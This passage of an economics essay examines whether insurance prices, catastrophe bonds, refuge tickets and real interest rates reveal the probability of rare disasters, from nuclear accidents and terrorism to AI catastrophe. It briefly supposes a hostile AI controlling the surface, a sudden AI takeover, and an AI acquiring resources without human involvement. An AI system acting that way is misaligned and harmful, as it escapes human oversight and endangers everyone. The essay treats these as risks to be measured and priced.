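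That month the Atomic Energy Commission, the government body in charge of nuclear power, published a study of what an accident at a large reactor might do. It estimated that a complete meltdown could kill anywhere from nobody to 3,400 people and cause between $500,000 and $7 billion of property damage. Some experts refused to put a number on the probability, while others suggested figures between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year.

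The insurers had almost no other evidence, and Butler describes their pricing as "flying by the seat of your pants". They looked at suspension bridges and ocean liners, which are also very valuable and very rarely destroyed, but learned nothing conclusive. They also looked at what banks charge for promising to lend money on demand, which was 0.25% to 0.5% of the sum a year, or $150,000 to $300,000 on $60 million. The insurers' own quotes ranged from $30,500 for the least hazardous sites to $364,000 for a large power station.

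For each reactor, they set a price for the first $1 million of cover, based on the reactor's type, use, power, location and containment. They then priced each further million from a fixed schedule. The table applies the schedule to the $364,000 quote. The last column assumes that 70% of the premium was for losses, because the pools set aside 67% to 75% of premiums for losses.

| Layer | Price per $1 million of cover | Yearly chance of a loss that this implies |
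|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $56,000 | 3.9% |
| $1 million to $5 million | $28,000 | 2.0% |
| $5 million to $10 million | $11,200 | 0.8% |
| $10 million to $20 million | $5,600 | 0.4% |
| $20 million to $40 million | $2,800 | 0.2% |
| $40 million to $60 million | $1,400 | 0.1% |

The price of the top layer seems to imply that an accident costing more than $40 million would happen about once in 1,000 years at such a reactor, which is 100 times the highest probability that the Commission's experts had given for a major accident. But the insurers charged at least $1,000 per $1 million of coverage on any power reactor, however remote the danger, because they thought anybody who puts that much money at risk should be paid for it. Even a reactor that could never fail would have seemed to have a yearly accident probability of 0.07%, so the gap doesn't show that the insurers were 100 times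 as worried as the experts.

In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. It required operators of large reactors to buy all the private cover available ($60 million), added $500 million of government cover, and limited everyone's combined liability for one accident to the $560 million total. That was 8% of the worst property damage estimated in the Atomic Energy Commission's study. Private cover was less than 1% of it, so even a perfectly accurate premium would have reflected only the first $60 million of losses from an accident.

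The insurers expected their prices to be wrong, so the nuclear pools put the part of each premium meant for losses into a reserve and refunded whatever was left after ten years. McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* (1968) reports that from 1957 to 1967 the pools put about $12 million into the reserve and incurred only $112,000 in losses. Most of those losses came from two claims, one of them over a worker's death at a Rhode Island fuel plant. Customers who had paid $357,000 in 1958 got $241,000 back in 1968. A forecast based on the 1958 premiums, without the refund, would have greatly overestimated the pools' losses.

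Even so, the quiet decade didn't prove that the premiums were too high. At the end of 1966 the pools insured only seven power reactors, all fairly small. If all seven had run for ten years, each with a one in 400 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of having none would still have been 84%. McClure admitted that the pools did not know whether their prices were about right.

In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. A 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

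Trout takes this as evidence that insurers can price a rare catastrophe in advance. It is one of the results that most supports using insurance prices as forecasts. However, the 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have learned from an accident that happened after the 1975 study. The result also depends on how much of the premium the 1981 study treated as load, which for nuclear insurance was mostly a matter of judgement.

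Comparisons between reactors are more convincing. American Nuclear Insurers, the pools' successor, inspects each site and adds a surcharge if it finds weaknesses. According to the same article, these surcharges correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. An outsider could therefore have learned something from the reactors' relative premiums about which were safer.

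The private insurance limit has hardly grown in real terms since 1957, because consumer prices have risen more than tenfold. The limit is now $500 million per site, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In the early 2020s, when it was $450 million, a site with one reactor paid about $1.3 million a year in premiums. That is 0.29% of the limit, about half the rate quoted for a large plant in 1959.

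The operators of all American reactors would share the cost of an accident at any one of them above the private insurance limit, up to $158 million per reactor. This raises the total cover to more than $16 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that operators would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, and that Congress would have to approve any compensation beyond the total. No accident has yet used up the private layer, so the operators have never had to pay. Because they also pay nothing in advance, the largest layer of nuclear cover has no premium from which to infer the probability of an accident large enough to reach it.

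The insurers also excluded nuclear accidents from nearly all their ordinary policies, starting in 1958. Each company had already promised the pools as much as it was willing to lose, and the exclusions kept one accident from costing it more. They were a poor predictor of imminent losses, since the Three Mile Island accident happened 21 years later.

### Terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial property policies at no extra charge, despite some warning of the risk. In 1992 and 1993, after IRA bombs in London, British insurers withdrew cover, and the British government helped set up a reinsurer, Pool Re, to restore it. Terrorists also bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. These attacks cost insurers hundreds of millions of dollars, but American insurers hardly reacted.

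The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any earlier event. Reinsurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it, and insurers had to do the same. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts that Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover, and afterwards paid $6.9 million for $150 million. The price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

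If these prices had equalled the expected loss, and any attack would have used up the full limit, the first would imply an attack on O'Hare once in 6,000 years, and the second once in 22 years. Neither is a believable forecast. Before the attacks, the insurers had not studied the risk closely. Afterwards they were short of capital, nobody had a model of the risk, and any insurer still selling terrorism cover could ask almost any price. Some of the increase was a justified change of opinion about the risk, but we can't tell how much from the price.

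In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and promises them federal help with very large losses. Under the terms agreed in 2019, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of policy involved. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until losses across the industry reach $100 billion.

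Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in such premiums, and an attack costs its customers $1.2 billion. The insurer pays the first $200 million, which is its deductible, and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The government pays the other $800 million. If the attack cost $2.2 billion instead, the insurer would pay only $200 million more. When the insurer decides what to charge, it therefore counts only 20 cents of each extra dollar of damage above the deductible.

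The government charges no premium for its share of terrorism losses. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain that the Treasury must instead recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial policies, if the industry's losses stay below a threshold set by law. They also cite a scenario from the Treasury's yearly estimates of terrorism losses, in which an attack on nuclear power plants costs more than $240 billion. That is more than twice the $100 billion cap, so most of the loss would be covered by neither the premiums nor the federal promise.

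Once the federal promise was in place, the share of large American companies with terrorism cover rose from about a quarter in 2003 to more than half by 2005, while prices fell, according to surveys by the broker Marsh. Insurers now have models of terrorist attacks, and there is some evidence that they charge different industries different prices. Underwriters remain very unsure about the models but think they are better than nothing.

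These premiums have been nearly all profit so far because the United States has had no other attack on the scale of September 11. They were low partly because the government agreed to cover the largest losses for free, so the fall in prices does not show that insurers thought terrorism had become less likely. Reinsurers had also rebuilt their capital by then, which would have lowered prices even without the Act.

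Investors took much longer to return. In 2019 Pool Re sold a catastrophe bond covering terrorism in Britain, but the first to cover US terrorism came almost 25 years after the September 11 attacks. *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond is the first ever to cover US terrorism risk* (Evans, July 2026) reports that the bond gives the insurer $67.5 million of protection, which is less than 0.1% of the size of the federal programme.

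The bond could help forecasters in a way that ordinary terrorism premiums can't, because investors will trade it after it is issued. If its spread jumped after an intelligence warning while spreads on hurricane bonds didn't change, that would be evidence about terrorism. But a multiple borrowed from hurricane bonds would be a poor guide to the probability of an attack, because terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can respond to better security by attacking somewhere else.

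### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds that would pay out to poor countries during a pandemic. This time everyone involved knew about the danger in advance. The modelling firm AIR had simulated outbreaks, and investors could read its estimates before they bid.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $225 million | $95 million |
| Main diseases | Influenza and coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and several other viruses |
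| Modelled expected loss per year | About 3.6% | About 7.7% |
| Spread | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Multiple | 1.8 | 1.4 |

These multiples are surprisingly low for a new kind of risk, because the experiments on ambiguity suggest a large load for a danger with so little data. For American hurricane bonds with the same expected losses, Bodoff and Gan's formula gives spreads of 11.9% for Class A and 21.8% for Class B, and investors accepted about half of that. A forecaster who divided the Class B spread by 3, the average multiple for cat bonds in the 2010s and early 2020s, would have estimated an expected loss of 3.7%, less than half of AIR's estimate.

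The most likely reason is that specialist funds already held a lot of hurricane risk, so a pandemic bond made their portfolios safer, as a first AI bond might. Pandemic losses were unrelated to hurricane losses, but not to losses in the rest of the economy. American shares fell by about a third between February 19 and March 23, 2020, just as the pandemic was making a loss on the bonds likely, so an investor who held both lost money on both. The spreads of 2017 left little room for a load to cover the risk of both losses happening together. Similarly, buyers of the safest credit securities before 2008 had not charged for the chance of a severe recession.

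A coronavirus outbreak triggered a payout only if it lasted at least 12 weeks, killed at least 20 people in a second eligible country, and was still growing in the world's poorest countries. The share of principal that investors lost then depended on the disease, the number of deaths and the number of countries affected. The Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020 killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo but only a few in neighbouring Uganda, so investors in Class B lost nothing.

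As the new coronavirus spread in February 2020, dealers sharply cut their quotes for the Class B bonds, weeks before the rules allowed any payout. The bonds were due to mature in July, so investors would either get their principal back within five months or lose some or all of it. This made the price easier to interpret than most. Ignoring interest and risk aversion, a price of 60 cents on the dollar would mean an expected loss of 40%.

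Even that number would not have been a forecast of the pandemic's severity. By late February China had reported more than 2,500 deaths, and traders were mostly betting on whether cases in poor countries would grow fast enough, and early enough, to meet the formula's conditions. A pandemic that killed millions in rich countries but reached poor ones only in August would have left the bond at full value.

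The last condition, growth in the poorest countries, delayed the payout until mid-April, when more than 100,000 people had died worldwide. Class B investors lost all their principal and Class A investors lost a sixth of theirs, for a combined loss of $132.5 million. Including related contracts, the World Bank received $195.84 million. It later dropped its plans for a second set of bonds, so there is no post-pandemic price to compare with the 2017 spreads.

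The loss doesn't show that AIR's estimate was wrong. A yearly expected loss of 7.7% implies at least a 21% chance of some loss over three years, so a loss in that time is not surprising. One event also can't establish whether the true yearly expected loss was 4%, 7.7% or 15%.

### Whether the cases share a pattern

Terrorism almost perfectly fits a pattern in which markets underprice a kind of disaster before it first happens, overprice it just afterward, and stabilize once a government limits the loss. The other two cases fit this pattern much less well.

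Nuclear insurers, covering a disaster that had never happened, charged far more than their early losses justified. Investors in pandemic bonds accepted a low load, but on a substantial expected loss. Both groups accounted for the danger, whereas property insurers ignored terrorism. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains such differences by distinguishing risks that insurers know about but can't measure from risks they haven't thought of. It adds that life insurers, who model epidemics and hold capital against them, coped fairly well with COVID-19, while insurers of lost business income took heavy losses.

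The insurers surprised by terrorism and pandemic losses could have foreseen both. By 2001 terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center once, and after the SARS epidemic many insurers had added virus exclusions to their policies. A better explanation than lack of foresight is that nuclear operators and the World Bank each asked for cover against one named danger, so somebody had to estimate its probability. Terrorism cover was included in property policies at no extra charge, and nobody's pay depended on estimating the risk. This explanation was also fitted after the events, and to only a handful of cases. If it is right, silent AI cover, provided by policies that neither name nor exclude AI, should be too cheap for the same reason terrorism cover was in 2000, while explicit AI cover is more likely to be too expensive or hard to buy.

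The evidence that insurers overprice after a disaster comes mainly from terrorism insurance and from the jump in reinsurance prices after Hurricane Andrew. In both cases the disaster also destroyed insurers' capital, so it's hard to tell how much of the price increase came from fear and how much from the underwriting cycle. An AI accident that cost insurers $30 billion would probably both frighten them and deplete their capital. The accident would be important evidence about AI risk, but the rise in premiums afterwards would add almost nothing to that evidence.

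Insurers did not always need a government to limit their losses before they would quote a price. The nuclear pools sold their first policy six months before the Price-Anderson Act, and the pandemic bonds never had a government cap. All these contracts had a known maximum loss: $60 million for the pools, the principal for the bond investors, and a deductible plus a fifth of the remainder for terrorism insurers. Either a government or an ordinary policy limit can set that maximum. This makes the price steadier but leaves the worst cases out of the price.

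## Losses that no contract can price

A contract's limit caps what its seller can lose, so harm above the limit doesn't affect the price. Insurers would never pay for some other harms, either because no court would award damages for them or because nobody would be left to file a claim.

### Harm above the limit

An insurer can work out the expected payout on any layer from a curve that gives, for every amount x, the yearly probability that the loss exceeds x. If the layer starts at a and stops at b, the expected payout is the area under the curve between them:

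expected payout = ∫ₐᵇ P(loss > x) dx

The layer pays its first dollar if the loss passes a, its second if the loss passes a + 1, and so on, so the insurer is adding up the chances of paying each dollar. For the invented cat bond, the curve is at 3% between $200 million and $250 million, and at 2% between $250 million and $300 million:

0.03 × $50 million + 0.02 × $50 million = $2.5 million

This matches the earlier calculation, and the curve above $300 million plays no part in it.

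Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss above $300 million and, for simplicity, no chance of a smaller one. In a mild world all of these losses are $500 million, while in a severe world a tenth of them reach $1 trillion.

| | Mild world | Severe world |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a $500 million loss | 1% | 0.9% |
| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss | 0 | 0.1% |
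| Expected payout, policy with a $300 million limit | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected payout, layer from $300 million to $1 billion | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected payout, layer from $1 billion to $2 billion | 0 | $1 million |
| Expected total loss | $5 million | about $1 billion |

The expected harm is 200 times greater in the severe world, yet an insurer that knew everything about both worlds would charge the same for the $300 million policy in each. The next layer costs a little more in the severe world, but an ordinary difference in load could hide that. Only the highest layer has a clearly different price in the two worlds, but a minimum charge like the nuclear pools' would raise its price in the mild world to $1 million too.

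### Harm that nobody has to pay for

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes, which can be much less than the harm. American courts generally refuse damages for purely financial losses to people who suffered no injury or property damage. If an AI agent wrecked the machinery at a port, the port could sue for the cost of repairs, but a distant factory that ran out of parts usually could not sue for its lost income. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it triggered a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Even a liability policy with no limit would then cover only a few percent of the harm.

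A company also can't lose more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment is worth only what the loser can pay. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million. It would not pay close to $1 billion a year for full cover. It would also reject a safety measure that cost $50 million a year and halved the risk, because the measure would save the developer only $5 million a year, even though it would save other people about $495 million.

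The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for such risks in advance, when smaller accidents happen. If courts expected one $1 trillion disaster for every 1,000 accidents of a certain kind, they could add $1 billion in punitive damages to the award for each accident. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that this would work. It might violate the constitutional right to due process, accidents that correlate with disasters may be hard to find, and juries' guesses about the correlation would vary widely. The damages would also have little effect on insurance prices, because several American states, including California and New York, don't allow insurers to cover punitive damages.

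Insurers are judgment-proof too. The invented reinsurer with $5 billion of capital sells $20 billion of limits, which is safe as long as its customers rarely claim together. If one AI disaster made them all claim in full, it would pay about $5 billion and go bankrupt. With a 0.1% chance of such a disaster each year, the customers' expected claims are $20 million a year, but the reinsurer's owners expect to lose only $5 million. A price that satisfies the owners could therefore understate this risk by a factor of four. Regulators and credit rating agencies push insurers to hold more capital, but a $1 trillion claim would exceed the capital of all the world's reinsurers combined. Trout points out that governments are judgment-proof as well for existential risks (those that could end humanity or permanently wreck its future).

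### Losses larger than any on record

For some kinds of disaster, most of the expected harm comes from events that have never happened. In an abstract for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that the severity of many disasters seems to follow a power law, which has a "fat tail" of very large events. He added that most of the predicted harm from wars and earthquakes comes from events that would kill most people on Earth.

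Under a power law, the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. If α is above 1, the average loss is mα / (α − 1), and losses above a threshold T contribute a share (m / T)^(α − 1) of that average.

If m is $1 million and α is 1.1, the average loss is $11 million. Half of that average comes from losses above $1 billion, although only one loss in 2,000 is that large. An insurer with 500 past claims would have a 78% chance of never having seen one. Its claims would then average about $5.5 million, half the true figure, and it could not detect the error from its own records.

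Estimating α from past claims doesn't solve the problem. With 50 claims, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.16. If the insurer estimated 1.26 when the truth was 1.1, it would calculate an average loss of $4.8 million. If it estimated 0.94, the calculated average would be infinite, as it is whenever α is 1 or less. Real losses are limited by how much there is to lose, but the average would then depend almost entirely on that limit. Woods and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they inferred cyber losses from filed prices.

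Nobody knows whether AI losses follow a power law. Trout and colleagues see the worst incidents becoming more severe, from refund policies that a chatbot invented in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. That is weak evidence of a fat tail, because the largest loss on record would also grow if companies used more AI.

### When nobody can collect

The price of insurance against human extinction would not depend on how likely extinction is. An insurer that sold a policy paying $1 billion if humanity died out would never have to pay, so it could profitably charge one dollar whether the yearly chance of extinction was one in a billion or one in two, though no sensible buyer would pay even that. Investors in an extinction bond would likewise want no spread for the risk, since they would lose their principal only if everybody died.

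A collapse that left survivors would raise the same problem to a lesser degree. Somebody could in principle collect on a contract, but courts might have closed and money might be worthless. If buyers thought a contract had a 10% chance of being worth anything after a collapse, they would pay about a tenth of its normal price. A forecaster would have to guess that 10% to work out the probability of collapse from the price.

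In 2023 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, argued that AI companies should have to buy "apocalypse insurance", with premiums high enough to make reckless behaviour unaffordable. Companies would have to compensate the people at risk in advance, because nobody could claim after an extinction. For example, if a company's next model had a 0.01% chance of killing everybody, and a life was valued at $1 million, the company would owe each person $100, or about $800 billion in total.

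Soares meant this mainly as a way to make companies bear the risk they impose. The $800 billion can't serve as an independent forecast, because it is calculated from the 0.01% estimate. Trout's version, a government indemnity scheme, would get the probability by surveying experts. The probability would also be unusually hard to estimate. An analyst might assume that an AI could cause a disaster only if three safeguards failed, each with a 1% chance, and multiply these to get one in a million. But a single mistake can defeat several safeguards at once, as it did at Chernobyl, where operators had switched off safety systems before the accident. If there were a 0.1% chance of one mistake defeating all three, the true risk would be about 1,000 times the estimate. Large premiums might also drive companies to countries that didn't charge them.

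### Bets paid in advance and refuge tickets

A bet on the end of the world can work if the person who expects disaster gets the money first. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that lending money that is due after the supposed doomsday is equivalent to betting that the world will survive. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

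Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain only if he thinks there is more than a 50% chance of doom before repayment is due. But the bet is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who would otherwise borrow on a credit card would be glad to take it without believing in doom, and a lender might refuse because the borrower could default. In a large market for these bets, the price would reflect borrowers' credit as well as the probability of disaster.

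Hanson's solution, in *Refuge Markets* on Overcoming Bias, is to trade something that stays valuable until just before the end. He imagines a refuge in a mine, stocked with years of food and power and always occupied by forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Tickets for the amateurs' places would go on sale years ahead, and traders could then buy and sell them. A holiday resort matched to the refuge would sell tickets for the same dates. Some tickets of both kinds would be valid only if a particular event happened, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations.

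Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stay at the resort is worth $1,000 and a ticket valid only after a diplomatic break costs $20, so traders must think a break has a 2% chance of happening. A refuge ticket for the same event costs $500, so a place there after a break must be worth $25,000. If the refuge would raise the holder's chance of surviving a disaster by 50 percentage points, and the holder values survival at $5 million, the price implies a 1% chance that a disaster follows the break. The 1% depends on both assumptions, but a forecaster could compare tickets for different events without knowing the true figures.

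Comparing the two kinds of ticket also helps remove the effects of interest rates, general wealth and the local economy, according to Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort*. The comparison can't fully remove doubts about whether holders would reach the refuge in time or whether its managers would admit them. One reader objected that those in power would confiscate the tickets as soon as a real crisis approached. Hanson accepts that ticket sales wouldn't pay for the refuge, so somebody would have to subsidise the market to get the information it produced.

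*futarchy xrisks and near misses* argues that the main difficulty is that people are irrational about existential risks and markets can do little to correct them. A trader who wrongly ignores a 1% yearly risk will usually make money for decades before losing any. AI adds a further problem, because a refuge such as a mine full of food might protect people from a pandemic or a nuclear war, but probably not from a hostile AI that controlled the surface. If traders thought the refuge would be useless, tickets to it would be cheap even if they were certain that such an AI would arrive.

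*Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. A contract could pay in 2030 according to the price of refuge tickets that year, so traders could collect while the world was still intact. But the traders of 2030 would still face the same problem, and the contract fails if the disaster comes without warning.

### What interest rates might reflect

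In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that a price with these properties already exists. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, should raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) whether it goes well or badly. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. When fewer people save, borrowers have to offer higher rates. The standard equation is:

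r = ρ + σg

In the equation r = ρ + σg, r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate, σ measures how much people dislike uneven spending over time, and ρ is how heavily they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to about 5%, and so would two extra percentage points of growth. If people were certain of the 30% yearly growth that some researchers expect from advanced AI, the rate would be 31%.

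Chow and colleagues then added uncertainty to the model. They used forecasts that implied a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, and assumed a 15% chance that it would cause extinction if it arrived. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. The actual American rate was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to the rate. They concluded that investors clearly did not expect transformative AI within ten years, and that anybody who disagreed should borrow money or bet that rates would rise.

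There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But expecting everyone to die together may affect people differently from expecting to die early themselves. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction may still plan for the other 50%, since money only matters if they survive.

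The theory also applies only to extinction. A disaster that ruined many people but left them alive would make savings more valuable, so fear of it should lower interest rates. An investor who feared both kinds of AI disaster might therefore accept an ordinary rate.

Even if the theory is right, the interest rate doesn't show whether AI will turn out well or badly. In Chow and colleagues' model, raising the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) make the point more formally in *Pricing Transformative AI*. An extra dollar is worthless in both "doom" and "bliss", their term for growth so fast that it ends scarcity, so beliefs about the two extremes have identical effects on asset prices. A forecaster could treat a low rate as evidence against both, but couldn't infer from a high rate which to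 expect.

Investors who expect AI to kill everyone face a milder version of the payoff problem when they bet on higher interest rates, because they can profit only if other investors come to agree with them before it happens. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden takeover would leave no time for this, but they think the bet would fail this way only if the takeover were very fast and the market very inefficient.

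### Tests of the interest-rate argument in 2025 and 2026

Real interest rates have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote. A bond's yield is the return to someone who buys it at today's price. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, put the American 30-year real yield at around 3% in August 2026, close to an 18-year high and 1.4 percentage points above its level at the end of 2022. If AI caused the whole increase, and the 2022 rate did not already reflect AI, Chow and colleagues' model would imply about a 24% chance of transformative AI within roughly twenty years.

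However, AI can raise interest rates even if nobody expects it to transform the world, because data centres are expensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies issued almost $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025, and governments were also borrowing heavily. In August the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) judged that data-centre investment was pushing rates up but that weaker housing investment was offsetting the effect for now.

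Analysts at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations rather than debt (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). If a fifth of the 1.4 points came from AI, the implied chance of transformative AI would fall from 24% to about 6%. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, partly over fears of tighter rules for data centres, long-term yields hardly moved. This is some evidence that AI companies' borrowing is not behind the rise, but it covers only one week, and investors can sell AI shares without changing their minds about AI's long-term future.

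Studies of how yields respond to AI news are more careful tests. In the July 2026 version of their paper, now titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether chance could explain this, they repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the result was statistically significant for the 15 trading days on each side of a release (p = 0.04) but not for 30 (p = 0.13).

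Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, moved their predicted date for general AI closer after 17 of the releases and further away after 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that moved the date closer, the opposite of what the interest-rate argument seems to predict.

In a simple version of the theory, the average release either lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 points or lowered the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in the chance of doom or bliss adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%. That is hard to reconcile with a real interest rate of only 1.6% at the end of 2022. The fall in expected growth adds up to about 1.5 points, most of the American economy's normal growth, and it would be strange if better AI had persuaded investors to expect near-stagnation.

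Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones that mature on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't change their relative price. That price did change for long maturities, so beliefs about doom or bliss can't be the whole explanation.

The neutral rate is the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) adds up the changes in the estimated rate in the three days around each major AI release and finds a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none of it. Christensen and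 Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Investors could still have raised their expectations of AI gradually on other days, which a study of release dates would miss.

Economists have several explanations for why good news about AI might lower yields. Caleb Maresca, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which AI can do most human work. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains in such a model go mainly to people who own risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so save more. Another explanation is that AI makes rich people richer, and they save a larger share of their income. A third is that faster growth would help the American government repay its debts, although the price of insurance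 against its default didn't change much around the releases.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports a further result that none of these theories obviously explains. Yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Investors may think open-weight models will spread the gains from AI more widely, or they may think these models are more dangerous. Either belief could raise interest rates, so even this pattern can't show whether investors expect AI to do harm.

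## Proposals for markets that would reveal more about AI risk

Today's insurance contracts were not designed to measure extreme AI risk, and their prices measure it poorly. Researchers have proposed bonds, pools, surveys and compulsory exercises that might do better. Most of these proposals aim to compensate victims or make developers more careful, so any information about risk would be a by-product.

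### AI catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers proposes that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds directly, without an insurer. Developers would pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge that varies with a "Catastrophic Risk Index". A consortium or standards body would compile this safety score from the work of independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities. Developers would have to publish risk data and admit auditors, so investors would know more than they do now.

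The surcharge would make a developer's payments a poor guide to investors' opinions, because a formula would determine how the payments change. Suppose investors buy a bond at a spread of 12%, and a year later a worse safety score raises the spread to 14%. That increase reflects only the change in the score. The resale price would reflect investors' opinions. If the collateral earned 4%, a bond with a year left would sell for about $101.70 per $100 of principal if investors still thought 12% was enough, and for $100 if they thought 14% was right. Forecasters would therefore need resale prices, which are scarce even for hurricane bonds.

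The trigger also affects what the price measures, and AI Frontiers expects the market to show which kind works best. With a court trigger, investors lose principal when a court awards damages against the developer. This trigger is accurate about who was responsible, but it is slow. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 2%, and there is a 40% chance that a court then finds the developer liable before the bond's term ends, investors have a 0.8% yearly risk of losing principal. A forecaster who read that as the chance of a disaster would underestimate it by 60%.

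A parametric trigger might be an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without human involvement. It would pay out quickly, but it could do so when no harm had occurred, or fail to do so after a disaster. One reader of AI Frontiers asked how such a trigger would treat money held in the name of a human whom an AI controlled. The proposal suggests combining the parametric trigger with a court decision, so that a technical failure moves the payout into escrow and a court later releases it. The price would then reflect the chance that the failure happens and the court releases the payout.

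An industry-loss trigger removes the need to decide which company was at fault, though someone must still decide which losses AI caused. Every developer's bond would lose money in the same years, so differences between their spreads would reveal almost nothing about which developer was more dangerous. The general level of the spreads could still be a useful measure of risk across the industry.

AI Frontiers estimates that five large developers might each pay about $10 million a year for cover from a bond. At a spread of 10% to 14%, these payments would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral, and AI Frontiers thinks that could grow to several billion dollars within years. Each developer would start with $70 million to $100 million of cover, at most a third of what OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. The price of a bond that size couldn't separate the risk of a $1 billion accident from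 the risk of a $1 trillion one.

Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and that someone must still pay for a costly risk assessment before a bond can be sold. Investors would probably rely on that assessment, as they do for hurricane bonds.

### Whether unsold bonds would be a warning

Evidence on ambiguity gives strong reason to doubt AI Frontiers' claim that a failed sale would signal a higher risk than developers or regulators have assumed. In Kunreuther and colleagues' survey, actuaries charged about 11 times the expected loss when all the computer parts failed together and experts disagreed about the probability. Investors who applied that multiple to AI Frontiers' estimate of 2% would want a spread of about 22%. They would not buy a bond offered at 14%, even if they all thought 2% was the best estimate.

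The pandemic bonds of 2017 are counterevidence, because they covered a new kind of risk and investors still accepted spreads of less than twice the expected loss. But those investors had a modeller's estimates and little reason to think that the World Bank was hiding anything. Buyers of an AI bond would be dealing with a developer that knows far more than they do, and reinsurers tend to refuse a risk at any price when they suspect secrecy.

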